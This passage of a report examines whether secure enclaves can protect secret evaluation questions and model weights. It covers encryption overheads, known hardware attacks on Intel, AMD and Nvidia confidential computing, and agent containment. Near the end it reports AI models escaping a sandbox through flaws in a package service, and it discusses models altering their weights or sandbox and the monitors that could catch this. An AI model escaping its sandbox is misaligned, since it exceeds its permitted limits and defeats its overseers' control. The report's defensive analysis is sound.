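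According to Nvidia's post, calculations inside the GPU run at full speed. The delay comes from encrypting data passing between the CPU and the GPU, at roughly 4 gigabytes per second. Filling an 80-gigabyte chip with weights would take about 20 seconds at that rate, but this only needs to happen once. During the test, the traffic is mainly short pieces of text and instructions to the GPU.

| Measured by | Model and hardware | Cost of the protection |
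|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 | 6.9% lower speed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B on one H200 | 8.8% lower speed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B at 4 bits on one H100 | None measurable |
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, on B300 chips | 1.0–7.5% lower output |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s | 6.7% more time |
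| McCann-Sayles and Verma | The same, while recording the model's internal values | 33.4% more time |

The result for the 70-billion-parameter model looks better than it is, because the model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second on that set-up, so slowly that a little encryption made no difference. The B300 figures, from Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, are closer to what an evaluator would face because they cover a large model handling 4 to 256 requests at once, though Nvidia also sells the chips. A 7.5% loss would stretch a 60-hour batch of tests to about 65 hours.

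The last two rows come from a trial run by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain to find out whether evaluators could study a model's internals inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it on the blog of Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave. The trial used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, so it did not put anyone's secrets at risk. Pour Demain used a free tool from UK AISI that copies the model's activations as each layer runs.

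That tool accounts for most of the extra time. Generating one token takes hundreds of separate GPU operations, and serving software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool can't copy anything during a replay, so it turns the recording off. The processor then has to send each instruction separately, and each one passes through encryption. At that rate a 60-hour batch would take 80 hours and miss a 72-hour deadline. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid much of the delay by turning off the recording only for the layers under study.

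### Why commercial confidential inference is different

Several companies already run everyday AI services in enclaves or similar protected systems, a practice called confidential inference. Most of these services hide customers' prompts from whoever operates the machines, and some also protect a developer's weights from the cloud company that hosts them.

Microsoft's version, as Bicakci describes it, runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved model, software and system prompt. Anthropic has published a design that also covers the privacy of prompts and outputs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple says it can't read them. Meta built a similar service so that WhatsApp could summarise encrypted messages without letting Meta see them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security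 from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit before the launch found several flaws that broke this promise, and that Meta has since fixed them.

In all these services, the provider chooses the model and writes the software. Customers may be able to check an attestation report, but they don't approve the code for each run and can't bring in a hidden scoring program. A double-blind evaluation requires both sides to approve every run and agree in advance on who gets the results.

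An evaluator with secret questions could still consider a commercial service. If the provider really can't read the prompts, the questions stay private without months of negotiation. That might be enough for an ordinary benchmark on a model that is already public.

It is much less suitable for dangerous-capability tests. These often need an unreleased or helpful-only model, and a developer has good reason not to offer one on a service where it can't see misuse. The service may also have its own filters. NCC Group (2025) examined components including "AI Safety Modules" in its review of Google's Private AI Compute, which serves phone apps. Filters like these might well block the questions in the biology example.

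Google's disconnected hardware comes closer to what such an evaluator needs, because the evaluator could run a secret test there without asking Google to approve each run. Google would still choose the version of Gemini.

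## What can secure enclaves not guarantee?

An enclave keeps the connection between two systems that an air gap would remove, and relies on a chip and the software loaded into it to protect the data. Defeating an air gap requires carrying something across it, while an attacker can defeat an enclave through a flaw in the chip or software, the secret keys behind the attestation reports, or access to the machine itself. Researchers demonstrated attacks of all these kinds in 2025 and 2026.

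### Trust in companies, keys and code

Both sides of a double-blind test rely on the chip maker to guard its keys and not to collude with the cloud company. A government with authority over both companies could undermine that trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, points to national security letters. These are US demands for records that come with a gag order, so a cloud company can't tell its customer that it received one. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The post also suggests that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of their chips and could have to hand them over, though it calls this speculative. A foreign institute that wants to keep its questions from the US government should take this possibility seriously, since Google, Intel and Nvidia are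 all American.

Trask and colleagues warn that a flaw in any layer of the software inside an enclave could break its protection. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it identifies the software without showing that it is free of flaws. Each side can refuse machines whose firmware is older than a chosen version, but this helps only after someone has found the flaw and the manufacturer has fixed it.

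The processors themselves had flaws too. The main protections for whole virtual machines are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that gave a malicious cloud host full access to memory protected by SEV-SNP. It needed no physical access and worked every time. *Mior* (September 2026) reports another software-only attack, which also lets the host forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a further leak from AMD's protected machines.

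The Gemini pilot ran on Intel's TDX, so these AMD flaws would not have affected it. But Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *TDXRay* that a malicious host can indirectly infer sensitive data from a TDX machine, and they single out language models that process private prompts. Intel replies in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its programmers follow Intel's guidance. An evaluator would therefore need to check that the developer's inference code follows that guidance, which is difficult if the developer has blacked out part of the code.

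The encrypted link into the enclave may also be less secure than it appears. A key in the attestation report is supposed to tie the link to one particular enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this. None stopped an attacker from diverting a connection to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks what software a server runs but not where the server is.

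### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the server. WireTap used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, which SecurityWeek also covered, needed a device costing about $50. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to newer servers, again for less than $1,000.

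TEE.fail is the most serious of the three attacks for AI testing. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, they could run AI workloads outside Nvidia's protection while making them appear protected. A developer could carry out every check described earlier and still send its weights to an unprotected computer.

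The manufacturers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it never designed the product to stop them. AMD said it planned no mitigation. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by Wombatech (2025). No criminal use of TEE.fail was known when the researchers disclosed it. The Ritual employee argues in the post that the weakness will last as long as the hardware, because an update to the processor's internal code can't repair it.

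The attacks became more practical in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact device that someone can install in minutes. It runs at full speed, whereas earlier devices for this type of memory were bulky and slowed the server down, which made them easier to notice. An attacker can use it to interfere with protected machines on Intel and AMD processors, and to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

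| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Protection it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel SGX, an older design for single programs |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical access and a device costing about $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through stolen keys, Nvidia's GPUs |
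| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, a cheap device and control of the server | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked and Mior | 2026 | Control of the server's software | AMD SEV-SNP |

### Why the owner of the building matters

In a large cloud data centre, an attacker would have to get a device past the guards. The Ritual employee's post lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites, and it estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once someone reaches the machine. Insiders could still carry out an attack. KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities behind Battering RAM, mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for the attack, and says it leaves no trace.

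An enclave on the evaluator's premises is supposed to protect the weights from the same people who control the building. They can spend weeks alone with the server and also control its software, so they meet both of DDRop's conditions. An air gap does not stop them, because they are already inside it. The enclave would still help against a remote intruder or a careless administrator. Against a dishonest insider with some skill, the developer would be relying mainly on contracts and background checks, much as if it had handed over the weights unprotected.

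If the enclave is in the developer's building, the evaluator faces the same problem, but with its questions at risk. A site that belongs to neither side is safer for both. If no such site is available, the two sides could put the server in a sealed case, film it and require a representative of each side to be present whenever anyone opens the room.

A remote user also needs evidence of where the machine is. According to the Ritual employee's post, a standard TDX report from Google's cloud shows that the processor is genuine but not that it is in a Google data centre. The Gemini pilot used a Google product that adds the company's own signature. The signature made the testers more dependent on Google but also gave them useful evidence that the server was in a data centre guarded by Google.

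Intel has designed a standard way for data-centre operators to sign a statement that they control a particular machine, but the tools for this were not yet available when the post appeared. Such a statement would not reassure a developer if the evaluator ran the data centre.

### From one protected chip to many

Models too large for the pilot's single H100 need protection that covers several GPUs. On the H100 and H200, Nvidia protects a group of GPUs by assigning the whole group to one customer and treating the links between them as private. The newer B200 and B300 can encrypt those links. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 server can be divided into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

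A group of eight B300s can hold Kimi K3, but the invented 2-trillion-parameter model needs a second server to handle 50 conversations at once.

If the model fits on one server, the evaluator can run a separate copy on each of several servers and divide the conversations among them, so the protected servers don't need to exchange data during a run. A model too large for one server is much harder to protect. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends over a slow encrypted path. They did not measure the slowdown. Trask and colleagues name clusters of several servers as their next step.

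Within one server, the loss of speed depends heavily on the software:

| Measured by | Set-up | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software adapted for confidential mode | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software, answers of about 2,000 tokens | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
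| Yin and Wang | One B300, default settings | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, one scheduling setting changed | 9% |

Both studies support Nvidia's explanation that most of the loss on a single GPU comes from exchanges with the processor. Standard serving software makes many small exchanges and relies on overlapping them with other work, but confidential mode prevents that overlap. Both pairs of authors work for confidential-computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, and Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. A 3% loss would lengthen a 60-hour batch of tests to about 62 hours, while a 35% loss would lengthen it to 92 hours and miss a 72-hour deadline.

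Agent tests may fall towards the high end of this range. An agent reads a long history at each step and often writes only a short command. Asad and Grunseid found the highest overhead on several GPUs when answers were short. Storing the past tokens avoids this rereading, but the server may move them off the GPU while a tool is running. In Yin and Wang's test, confidential mode increased the wait for the first new token after such a move from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The changed scheduling setting removed nearly all the extra delay.

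Using several GPUs in a B300 server also means trusting the program that sets up the links between them. That program runs outside the enclave, and Yin and Wang point out that users can't yet check it through attestation.

There seem to be no comparable public measurements for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Gekker and colleagues list Trainium and Amazon's Nitro system, but not TPUs, among the available hardware for protected computing. According to the Ritual employee's post, Nitro offers a weaker guarantee than TDX because it does not encrypt memory and users have to trust Amazon. Developers that run their models on TPUs or Trainium, as Anthropic does, might have to adapt their software to Nvidia's chips before using any of the set-ups in the table.

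### An enclave does not contain an agent

An enclave protects the software inside it from the machine's owner. A hacking test needs to protect outside systems from the agent being tested. An enclave with an open internet connection would not stop the agent from attacking those systems, and would hide its commands from the data centre's operators.

Approving all the code before a run works for a list of questions, which is all that either pilot used. An agent, however, writes new commands during the run, so nobody can approve them beforehand. The two sides could approve the program that carries out the commands, but that program could also carry out harmful ones. Limiting the agent to an approved list of functions doesn't help either, because a realistic hacking task requires it to open network connections and write files.

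Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could still make such tests safer. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights, agent loop or sandbox, the measurements would stop matching and the machine would halt. But their paper describes measuring each layer as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring during the test to catch a later change. It could still miss an escape that left the measured files unchanged. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through flaws in a package service, which they could have done without altering their own sandbox.

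*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reviews the research on protecting agents with enclaves. It finds that tools and external services usually remain outside the protected area, and that no established framework covers an agent from end to end.

A combined design would put the model in an enclave and the tools in a sealed sandbox. In the simplest version, the evaluator keeps the agent loop and the sandbox on its own premises and connects only the loop to the enclave, over an encrypted link. The developer can't read the traffic, and the weights stay in a guarded data centre. The design would need several other parts:

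- **A fixed inference program.** Both sides approve it in advance. It accepts text and returns text, so the developer does not need to approve the agent's commands.
- **A limit on output.** The 3,000 runs in the earlier example would generate about 2.4 gigabytes of text. A thief would need roughly 200 gigabytes for a compressed copy of the invented model, so a cap of 3 gigabytes would allow the test but not the theft.
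- **Monitoring on the evaluator's side.** The developer can't see what the agent is doing, so the evaluator has to watch the run and be able to stop it at any hour.
- **An off switch for the developer.** It could shut down the enclave after an alarm without reading the test.

Because of the link, this is still not an air gap. If the evaluator can't host the sandbox, the practice network would have to go into protected machines too. These machines should be separate from the one that holds the model's weights, so that an agent that escapes its sandbox does not end up on the same machine as its own weights. Each machine would then have to verify the others, and Forough and colleagues list attestation across such chains of machines as an unsolved problem.

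### Why not compute on encrypted data?

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, which would remove the need to trust the chip maker or the guards. Secure multi-party computation splits the secret data among several computers so that none of them holds all of it.

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are both too slow for large models. Homomorphic encryption turns each number into a much larger object and each multiplication into a long calculation, while multi-party computation requires the computers to exchange messages throughout the work. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown at between 100 and 10,000 times, so a 60-hour batch of tests would take between 250 days and about 68 years.

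These methods are practical for much smaller calculations. The two millionaires in the earlier puzzle could do without an enclave.

### What the field still has to build

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted for their July 2026 agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, but did not place it among the ten most cost-effective measures. As evidence of its importance, the agenda notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for this kind of protection or included it in their plans.

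The agenda describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Chips from different manufacturers have no common attestation format, so an evaluator who moves a test from one cloud to another may have to redo the checks. Organisations also need reliable measurements of speed on different hardware and better ways to manage large numbers of encryption keys.

Most existing work covers inference, but developers also need to protect training. This gap also affects evaluators who want to fine-tune a model. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% loss of speed for training on eight B200s at the usual precision, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

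Monitoring may be harder. Gekker and colleagues want tools that can record faults and support an investigation without exposing what the enclave protects. After the July attack, investigators used detailed records to reconstruct what OpenAI's models had done. If the same thing happened in an enclave that erased everything at shutdown, investigators would have only the records both sides had agreed to keep.
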